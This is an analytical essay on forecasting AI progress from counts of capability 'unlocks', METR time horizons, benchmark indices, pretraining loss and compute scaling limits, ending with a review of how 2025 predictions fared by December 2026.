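He was unsure whether the slope had changed. The data also fitted a one-time bump when o3 was released, followed by something closer to the old rate. A single 50% increase in the horizon between 1 January and the release of GPT-5 on 7 August is enough to make a 210-day doubling time look like 135 days.

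Later results alone did not settle whether the slope had changed. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025, the horizon doubled every 263 days, slower than the historical trend. Opus 4.5 came out five days later, and including it shortens the doubling time to 133 days, much faster than the historical trend. The ECI is better evidence that the slope changed, because it has more benchmarks behind each score and covers a longer run of reasoning models.

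Greenblatt also doubted that METR's tasks could measure horizons much beyond eight hours. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years, and progress to feel fairly steady.

### Acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

In autumn 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal data and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that earlier period came after reasoning models arrived, so this is a second acceleration.

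The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

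METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the assessment's conclusions, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence.

The question of whether progress jumped once or sped up came up again with Claude Mythos, a new line of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the same points and found that they fit a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. On this reading, progress still accelerated, but by less, because part of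 the 1.9 figure comes from the jump.

AI's contribution to AI research is a reason to expect a change in slope. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers' work must go to double overall progress. Progress also comes from training compute, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and researchers' time. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her guess for October 2026 to about ten times. Anthropic's staff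 informally reported about twelve.

This is a simple model with assumed numbers, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. But an ability that speeds up AI research differs from an ordinary unlock, such as a new ability in mathematics, because it brings later advances forward as well as improving work in its own field.

Progress on the public index did not speed up over the same months. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year, almost exactly the existing trend. No model released between then and mid-August beat Fable 5. The data end before GPT-6 Astra, so they don't cover the autumn, and they leave out the unreleased models that mattered in METR's assessment.

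### A break in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that the best way to follow progress is to track how well base models predict text. He published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

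The objection is that the earlier pace was unusually slow. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI was widely understood to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Brockman had described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed a problem, applied the improvements it had saved up, and used computing power that was already available. The steep fall would then be a jump spread over several releases, and it should level off once OpenAI has caught up. Thirteen models from one company are too few to distinguish this from a lasting change, though another year of results might be enough.

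Pretraining loss also does not show the one unlock that the other measures do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

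OpenAI's loss does not show the ECI's 2024 bend, and the public ECI does not show the bend in OpenAI's loss in 2026. On 5 December 2026, METR researchers proposed that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, whereas most benchmarks now let it write at length before answering, so a model could improve at one without improving equally at the other. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

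### Are discoveries coming faster?

Benchmarks and loss measure progress only indirectly. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks at output instead. It uses dated records of discoveries in several fields to look for changes in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

Software vulnerabilities showed the sharpest change.

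| Source of vulnerability reports | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) |

Many of the extra reports concern minor flaws. In one commercial database, the number of vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10%. Attackers often exploit flaws months or years later, so that gap may close. Some of the increase may also reflect how much people now spend on searching for flaws.

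METR judged acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but AI makes papers easier to write, so the count is weak evidence of their worth. Famous lists of open problems are a better guide to importance, but they are so short that a single solution can greatly change the measured rate of progress. By August METR had found three problems from such lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026.

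METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress across seven long-running series, including data compression, the training speed of small networks and the number of operations needed in theory to multiply large matrices. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, with no sign of a change. METR found the overall result puzzling because AI had set individual records in similar problems. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, which would hide progress in the area that matters most for AI research.

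### What an average can hide

These results differ so much by field that a single trend line for all of AI may be misleading. Someone who believes in unlocks can also argue that any smooth trend hides them through averaging. If an index is a plain average of 38 benchmarks and a new ability raises one score from 5% to 90%, the index rises by just over 2 points. If this happens to a different benchmark every few weeks, the index climbs steadily even though each ability appears suddenly, much as small steps add up to a smooth loss curve in the quantization model.

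The ECI has the same weakness as a plain average. It describes each model by a single number, so an unusual strength appears mainly as a mismatch between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse than predicted on one for identifying where photographs were taken. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have nearly equal ECI scores, 161.1 and 161.6, yet Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. Sol's lost memory accounts for some of that gap, but nobody could have predicted the gap from the ECI.

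A single score may also have become a worse summary of a model's ability since reasoning models arrived. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used a method from intelligence testing to measure how much of the variation between models a single general factor explains. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, it explained 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released from September 2024. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation beneath a general ability. But the second figure comes from only four models, and by then the best models were close to full marks on some of the tests. When scores bunch together at the top, small chance differences make up more of the variation, so the general factor explains less of it even if the models haven't specialised.

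The reply about averages explains how unlocks could exist without showing up in the trend, but it isn't evidence that they do. It also works best for narrow abilities, while forecasters define an unlock as a broad one. An ability that improves many kinds of work should raise an index built from dozens of tests. Reasoning did, by several points at once in models that shared the same pretraining. Agency is harder to judge this way, because the index can reflect a new ability only if benchmarks for it already exist.

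## Can a rate of unlocks forecast what comes next?

Besiroglu gave Patel a rate of one unlock per three orders of magnitude of training compute. He thought about 3.5 orders were left, which at that rate would bring about 1.2 unlocks. But three events are very few for estimating a rate, and even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly could not know how many unlocks would come.

### How uncertain is a rate based on three events?

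The simplest model for counts like this is a Poisson process. Events arrive at random with a constant average rate, and the arrival of one does not change the chance of another. If the rate is λ unlocks per order of magnitude, the chance of exactly k unlocks over the next x orders is

P(k) = e^(−λx) · (λx)^k / k!

Three unlocks in nine orders give a central estimate of λ = 0.33 per order. The 90% interval runs from 0.09 per order (one unlock every 11 orders) to 0.86 (one every 1.2 orders). At the lower rate, there would be a 5% chance of three or more unlocks in nine orders, and at the upper rate, a 5% chance of three or fewer.

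The table applies the formula to the next 3.5 orders.

| Unlocks in the next 3.5 orders | Rate of 0.09 | Rate of 0.33 | Rate of 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 31% | 5% |
| One | 23% | 36% | 15% |
| Two | 4% | 21% | 22% |
| Three or more | 0.4% | 11% | 58% |

If three competences are missing, the bottom row gives the chance of getting all of them before compute runs short. That chance is 11% at the central rate, but anything from 0.4% to 58% is compatible with the past count. Averaging over the plausible rates gives 14% to 22%, depending on how likely the forecaster thought each rate was before looking at the record.

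The wait for three more unlocks is just as uncertain. Even if the rate were exactly one unlock per three orders of magnitude, the wait would average nine orders, with a 90% range of 2.5 to 19. Uncertainty about the rate widens that range to roughly 2 to 39.

Better compute figures would hardly improve the estimate. Even if the figure at one end of the record were off by a factor of 30, the widest margin that Epoch AI gives, the central rate would move only to 0.29 or 0.40 unlocks per order of magnitude of compute. Forecasters have too few unlocks to estimate the rate precisely. Estimating it to within 25% either way would take about 43 unlocks, which at the central rate would span about 130 orders of magnitude of compute.

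### Why the true uncertainty is larger

The Poisson interval is correct only if the model is, and there are reasons to doubt each part of it.

The rate of unlocks may not be constant. It could rise as AI helps with AI research, or fall as new ideas get harder to find.

Unlocks also don't look independent. Reasoning models had to be built on language models, so the third unlock could not have come before the second. The dates are also suspiciously even. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 3.5 years after AlexNet, GPT-3 followed 4.2 years later, and o1-preview came 4.3 years after that. If AlphaGo's win and GPT-3 had come at random moments in the 12 years between AlexNet and o1-preview, the chance of every gap being at least 3.5 years would be about 2%. Something steady may drive unlocks, in which case the next is due around late 2028 and the Poisson ranges are too wide. But each unlock could be dated by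 several different events, so the even spacing may come from the choice of events.

The choice of period is also a problem, because Besiroglu stopped counting just as reasoning arrived. When a period ends because an event has just happened, dividing the number of events by the period's length overstates the rate. The standard correction leaves out the last event, which gives two unlocks in nine orders of magnitude, or one per 4.5. The chance of at least three more in 3.5 orders then falls from 11% to 4%.

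A Poisson process also never runs out of events, whereas the argument depends on a limited number of competences. Suppose there were six at the start, each with the same chance of arriving in any given order of magnitude. Once three have arrived, three remain, and unlocks come at half the original rate.

Counting more finely makes the interval look more precise than it is. Counting eight unlocks in the same nine orders of magnitude would give a 90% interval of 0.44 to 1.6 unlocks per order, which is much narrower in relative terms, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

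The largest assumption is that future unlocks will arrive at the same rate as past ones. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) considered a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He treated the difficulty of each as unrelated to the others, so that solving two quickly gives no reason to expect the next to be easy. He called this fairly unrealistic. But anyone who projects a rate of unlocks has to assume the opposite, that agency will take about as long as language did, and there is little evidence for that either.

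### Do unlocks follow time or compute?

Training compute rose throughout the period in which the three unlocks arrived, so time and compute are confounded, meaning the data cannot show which one produced the unlocks. At one unlock every three years, three more would take about nine years. If unlocks instead depend on compute and arrive once per three orders of magnitude, three more would require nine orders of magnitude, and how long that takes depends on how fast compute grows.

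| Yearly growth of the largest training run | Years for three orders (one unlock) | Years for nine orders (three unlocks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.3 | 13 |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 23 |
| 1.4-fold | 21 | 62 |

Training compute for frontier language models has recently grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gives the lowest growth rate, for the period after companies can no longer increase their spending and have to rely on better chips. It estimates that training systems might grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, then take another 22 years to do so again. If unlocks depend on growth in compute, there would be about one in each period. If they arrive at a steady rate over time, there would be two in the first period and seven in the second.

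Davidson faced the same problem when he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036. He started with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of success after a run of failures. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. Davidson thought this was far too high, because the same rule implies a 50% chance in the first year of research. If the chance in the first year is set at 1/300 instead, the chance for the next year after 64 failures is 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is 4%.

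That calculation counts each year as one attempt. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years, which gave 8%, and each 1% increase in the largest training run, which gave 15%. The number of researchers and the amount of compute were both growing fast, so counting this way gives many more attempts in the same 16 years. The compute estimate was also higher because it used rough figures for the computation in brains and in evolution. Without them it was about 10%. He could not prove which measure was right, so he gave each one equal weight, reserved some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%.

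A better way to separate the two causes is to compare models from different dates that used the same compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with thousands of versions of open-weight models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceeded, then checked whether the curve still held for newer models. It held to within two percentage points on four of six benchmarks. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models scored above the curve, so the same compute produced better results over time.

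That suggests compute determines how fast some abilities advance, while new methods matter more for others, including one that Besiroglu counted as an unlock. But the main comparison covered models only up to March 2025, and three of its four periods lasted just three months. It also counted only pretraining compute, so growth in reinforcement learning compute would look like an effect of time.

The largest training run may also be the wrong measure of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, yet testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Other companies had put a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. Total research compute might therefore track unlocks more closely than the size of any single run.

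### What would a compute slowdown do?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used total research compute to work out how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A, and efficiency improves through experiments that use compute E:

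Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas, and λ measures how much more compute for experiments helps. Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025. In this model, that can happen only if F is a power law, Y ∝ (A · C)^γ. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, it follows that

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of total research compute.

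If compute growth halves, the growth of time horizons halves too. Better algorithms don't soften the blow, because finding them also takes compute.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but use the same methods. As predicted, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they did not consider the test decisive because it covered only two families. They estimate γ at about 0.45, so a thousandfold increase in compute with unchanged algorithms would make the time horizon about 23 times longer.

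They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute keeps growing at a similar pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Their model predicted that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the rate of unlocks depends on compute, the third unlock would likewise be delayed much more than the first.

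The model leaves out researchers. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly, and halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%. But the model also assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without much more hardware. That assumption looks weaker than it did in 2025, because METR guessed in late 2026 that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

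The fixed link between compute and time horizons also no longer seems to hold. METR estimates that recent models' time horizons double every three and a half months, half its earlier estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's data centre capacity grew threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the company's forecast implies about 2.5-fold growth a year after that. So the growth of time horizons sped up while OpenAI's compute growth did not. Slower compute growth would probably still slow progress, but by less than the model predicts if AI is doing much of the research.

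### How much further can training compute grow?

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030. The last column compares these estimates with Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Orders above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 to 2.8 |
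| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 2.3 to 4.0 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 2.1 to 5.6 |
| Unavoidable delays in the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 3.8 to 5.3 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts for chips and supporting equipment. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed to about 200 times Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of the largest known AI data centre at about 1.1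 gigawatts.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 2.6 orders of magnitude above Grok 4. At the central rate, that gives a 58% chance of at least one more unlock by 2030 and a 6% chance of at least three. Some of this growth has probably happened already. An estimate on the LessWrong page for *My picture of the present in AI* puts Claude Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would leave 2.3 orders of magnitude to go. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends the trend slightly further, to models that use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. Scaling that far would correspond to one unlock at Besiroglu's rate and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

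The trend will be hard to keep up. The largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, so leading developers have had to use a larger share of the supply or train for longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could still expand their share, but using all of it would increase their compute at most fivefold, or by 0.7 orders of magnitude.

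Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one or two years and a new chip factory four or five. Investors are also unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion before seeing what smaller ones earn. When OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, it was growing fast enough to reach $1 trillion worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

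These delays affect a company's total compute before they affect its largest training run, because the company can devote a bigger share of its compute to training for a year or two. Some projects also move much faster than usual; xAI, for example, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But if these estimates are roughly right, developers can reach two or three orders of magnitude above Grok 4 by about 2030, and any further orders of magnitude will take much longer.

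### How many unlocks are left?

A forecast of when all remote work will be automated also depends on how many unlocks are left. If one arrives every three years, the two to four that Barnett guesses remain would take 6 to 12 years, while ten would take 30.

People can easily underestimate that number if, as Erdil argued, they don't notice a missing ability until it becomes the main obstacle. Suppose a job requires three abilities, and an AI system succeeds at them 10%, 60% and 70% of the time. If the failures are independent, it completes the job about 4% of the time, and observers blame the weakest ability. Once developers raise that one to 95%, the system still fails about 60% of the time, and the other two weaknesses, which hardly mattered before, now look serious.

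He gave Barnett an example from tests by Colin Fraser, who had posted about the limits of language models. A model could search numbered files for a password at a dollar per command. The instructions said that if a file was empty, all lower-numbered files were too. Only one file contained the password, so it had to be the highest-numbered one, but reasoning models opened files at random. In another version, ten files cost a dollar each to open and the password was worth three dollars. Finding it would cost about five dollars on average, so the best choice was not to look, but models usually did.

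Neither puzzle requires much memory or difficult mathematics. Erdil therefore thought that models in early 2025 lacked at least two things, coherence over long periods and the common sense to act on what they knew. Someone using broader categories might have called both "agency" and counted one. Barnett replied that people kept proposing tests of this kind and models kept passing them soon afterwards. Erdil and Barnett can both be right if models always face another obstacle after overcoming one. A forecaster who found two competences missing each time would then keep predicting full automation in six years.

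Davidson modelled AGI as requiring separate achievements, and his forecast depends on how many are still missing. He compared different numbers of required achievements while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century of research the same. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The total hardly mattered because he assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing. Assuming that several were missing could have lowered the chance, but he left that out of his main estimate because it required controversial judgements about the state of AI, which anyone who counts unlocks also has to make.

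### Moravec's paradox

The abilities AI still lacks may also be harder to achieve than the ones it has gained. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as arithmetic and chess, are easy for computers, while tasks that people do without effort, such as picking up a cup, are hard for computers. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over a very long time, while abstract reasoning has had hardly any time to evolve.

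Erdil argued from Moravec's idea that AI will take longer to match people at tasks where they differ little in ability, because evolution has probably optimised those abilities. He did not think Moravec had stated this conclusion. People differ enormously at chess. Taking computers from club player to world champion level required a combined improvement of about five orders of magnitude in computing power and software. People's brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use, so evolution can't have done much to optimise them for chess. Barnett's example at the other extreme was assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do about equally well.

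Barnett added that people are impressed by rare skills, so they tend to overrate what AI gains when it masters mathematics. Most work depends on abilities so common that nobody notices them. If those abilities are also the hardest to build, games and mathematics came early because they were easy for machines, and dividing the number of remaining unlocks by the past rate gives too early a date.

Language fits this argument poorly. Nearly everyone learns to speak fluently, and evolution has presumably shaped that ability, yet AI became fluent before it became good at mathematics. Erdil acknowledged that his rule has counterexamples. The amount of training data may explain the order better. Language models could learn from trillions of words that people had already written, and in mathematics a computer can check the answers. There is no comparable record of people carrying out long projects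 or handling objects. Erdil gave the shortage of cheap real-world data as one reason to expect long delays. If data is the main obstacle, companies could pay to collect more, and AI might gain the missing abilities sooner than the evolutionary argument suggests.

Erdil had no trend in agency to extend, so besides counting unlocks he considered how much useful computation evolution might have done. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by 2030, with a long tail of possibilities in which even 10³¹ FLOP would not be enough.

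### Counting insights instead

The Median Group tried to base its forecast on a longer record. In 2018 it compiled a list of insights behind modern AI that goes back to China's Han dynasty. A review of forecasting models by Epoch AI describes how the group turned the list into a forecast:

1. Count the discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, a network design from the 1990s that helped networks remember earlier parts of a sequence.
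2. Fit a straight line to the running total since 1945, which gives a constant number of insights per year.
3. Choose a probability distribution for the share of all necessary insights that researchers have already found.
4. Combine the two to get a probability of AGI by each date.

Counting insights since 1945 gives many more events than counting unlocks since 2012, so random variation matters less. But extending the past rate in a straight line may predict too much progress or too little. Progress will slow if researchers found the easy insights first, and speed up if the field gains more people and better tools.

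The group lets users enter their own guess at the share already found or choose a Pareto distribution, which allows for very large totals. Suppose we apply a simple Pareto distribution to unlocks, so that the chance that the total is more than m times the number found so far is 1/m. With three found, there is a 50% chance that at most three are left, a 25% chance that more than nine are, and a 10% chance that more than 27 are. At one unlock every three years, the median time to find the rest is nine years, with a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. If the chance falls as 1/√m instead, the probability that at most three are left drops to 29%, and three past unlocks don't help us choose between these distributions.

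Epoch AI compared the Median Group's model with others, interpolating some of the probabilities. Its staff also weighted each model by how much they trusted it.

| Model | AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights (Median Group) | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Major changes in economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
| Past failures (Davidson) | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
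| Training compute compared with biology (Cotra) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |

The model in the second row builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson. It counts the few times the world economy changed to a much faster mode of growth, and measures the gaps between them in doublings of output instead of years. It has the same two problems as a count of unlocks, because there are very few events and the forecaster has to choose how to measure the gaps between them. The forecaster also has to guess whether AI will cause the next change.

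The first three models all give AGI a low chance by 2050 because they give substantial weight to the possibility that much remains to be discovered. The median date in the insights model is after the year 3000. Barnett got a much earlier date by assuming that only a few domains were left. Counting can therefore produce almost any date, depending on how many discoveries or domains the forecaster assumes remain.

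### Counting or extending a trend?

Continuous measures provide far more data. Zhang and colleagues had about 7,000 model versions and could test their curves on models released later. They estimated that the best models pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP of compute could reach 54% on the difficult mathematics problems. A later model's score can disprove such an estimate within months. The curves were only somewhat more accurate than assuming a constant score at every level of compute. The average error in the share of later models scoring below the predicted level was 2.2 percentage points for the curves and 3.6 for the constant score.

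But a trend cannot forecast an ability that has no benchmark yet, and it can fail when a new method arrives. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training could let models achieve more with the same compute, and their curve for mathematics did shift during the period when reasoning models appeared. A forecast that extended the earlier curve would have missed much of the change Besiroglu counted as an unlock.

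For the next year or two, a trend in a measure such as the time horizon is a better guide than the count of unlocks to progress on tasks that researchers can already test. The count is more useful as a reason to expect surprises. At the central rate, the chance of at least one more unlock over the next three orders of magnitude is 63%, but the 90% interval for the rate gives a range of 24% to 92%.

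Forecasters would also take a long time to discover that their rate was wrong. Suppose the rate doubled from one unlock every three years to two. Four would then arrive on average in the next six years, but the old rate would also produce four or more in 14% of six-year periods. Even after six years, a forecaster could not confidently tell a real acceleration from luck.

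## How have forecasts made from unlock counts held up?

Twenty months is too short to test a rate of one unlock every three years. But Erdil and Barnett also made more specific claims when they spoke in March 2025, as did Besiroglu and Erdil when they talked to Patel that April. Some were predictions, while others described results that would have changed the speaker's mind. If those results haven't happened, that doesn't count against him.

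| Speaker | Claim in spring 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Prediction: AI gains one more ability on a par with mathematics before 2030 | Met early, if agency counts |
| Erdil | Prediction: that ability is probably not agency | Depends on what agency means |
| Erdil | Prediction: AI can book a flight by the end of 2025 | Probably right, perhaps a little late |
| Barnett | Prediction: models might learn to stay coherent over long periods within a few years | Right for well-specified work |
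| Besiroglu | Prediction: 40% chance that OpenAI's revenue reaches $100 billion a year | Open, and looking more likely |
| Erdil | Would change his mind: competent play of Pokémon games without a known walkthrough | Partly met, in other games |
| Besiroglu | Would change his mind: finishing an arbitrary new game | Partly met |
| Besiroglu | Would change his mind: OpenAI revenue of about $500 billion a year | Not met |

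### Unfamiliar games

In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude spent two or three days stuck in a cave in Pokémon Red. Erdil found this revealing because the internet is full of walkthroughs for the game, and Claude could have told a human player how to get out but did not use that knowledge itself. He said that competent play of Pokémon games, especially ones whose walkthroughs the model did not know, would change his views more than revenue would. Besiroglu wanted to see a model download and finish a game it had never seen, with no tutorials and perhaps no earlier versions discussed online.

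GPT-6 Astra played the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 almost perfectly in September 2026. These games come closest to the forecast in how unfamiliar they are, but they are small grid puzzles, much simpler than most commercial games.

Astra has also finished a commercial game, Portal. The run took 24 hours and used $571 worth of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. Claude had failed to pursue one goal for that long in Pokémon. But Portal is a puzzle game from 2007, so many of the solutions may have been in Astra's training data.

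*ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) describes a faster success, in which Astra cleared the starting zone for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. Astra read data from the game's server and files of quest information instead of looking at the screen, so it already had much of what a new player has to discover by exploring.

*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) presents SpireClimb, a benchmark that Epoch AI made from a commercial card game and its sequel. Leading models could barely win months earlier, but now win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Players had discussed the original game online for years, which Besiroglu hoped to rule out, though the sequel is less familiar.

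Astra can therefore learn small games it has never seen and finish a long game it probably knew about. Besiroglu asked for both abilities in the same game, and none of these runs combined them.

### Revenue, errands and mathematics

Besiroglu's revenue test is easier to score. He told Patel that OpenAI earning $100 billion a year would not change his mind much, because people pay that much for all sorts of things, but $500 billion would. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. Its revenue growth had slowed from about 144% a quarter to 47%. If growth held at 47%, Anthropic would reach $500 billion a year by around the end of 2027, but after such a sharp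 slowdown, growth will probably keep slowing.

Revenue had already grown much faster than Erdil once expected. In November 2023 he guessed that the leading companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. The podcast host Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of $47 billion a year by May 2026. In March 2025 Erdil told Barnett that he had been too pessimistic about revenue, and that this was probably the most informative thing he had learned over the previous year. He had also expected gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad to take about twice as long as it did.

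Erdil's prediction about flights was modest. At the time, Barnett was trying out Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which kept repeating itself and got stuck on pages where the button to continue did not say "next". By mid-2026, an AI manager that Wiblin described had found electricity and broadband suppliers for a Stockholm café and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. Booking a flight is easier than that, so Erdil was probably right, although the café opened some months after his deadline.

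AI models have also largely overcome a weakness that Erdil and Besiroglu stressed in April 2025. Erdil told Patel that he had seen no reasoning model make an interesting connection between two fields, despite the models having far more knowledge than any person. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof used a technique from a very different branch of mathematics. Wiblin was unsure how impressed to be, partly because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it had used on problems the model failed to solve. AI systems have since solved other famous problems. The usual catalog treats this progress as part of the third unlock, but it removes one of Erdil's reasons for thinking that AI had a long way to go.

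### Long software projects

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected that making them work would take another decade. Two months later he wrote that his profession was being "dramatically refactored". Wiblin traces the change to Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November. Over the following weeks, tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave it to work alone on a substantial project. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

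Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two much longer software projects, each of which would take a person between 3 and 30 years. Agents using models available in early 2026 completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. A person spent an hour or two writing the initial guidance and sometimes reminded the agents to keep going or tidy their code. The code was poor and had bugs, but one project came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects.

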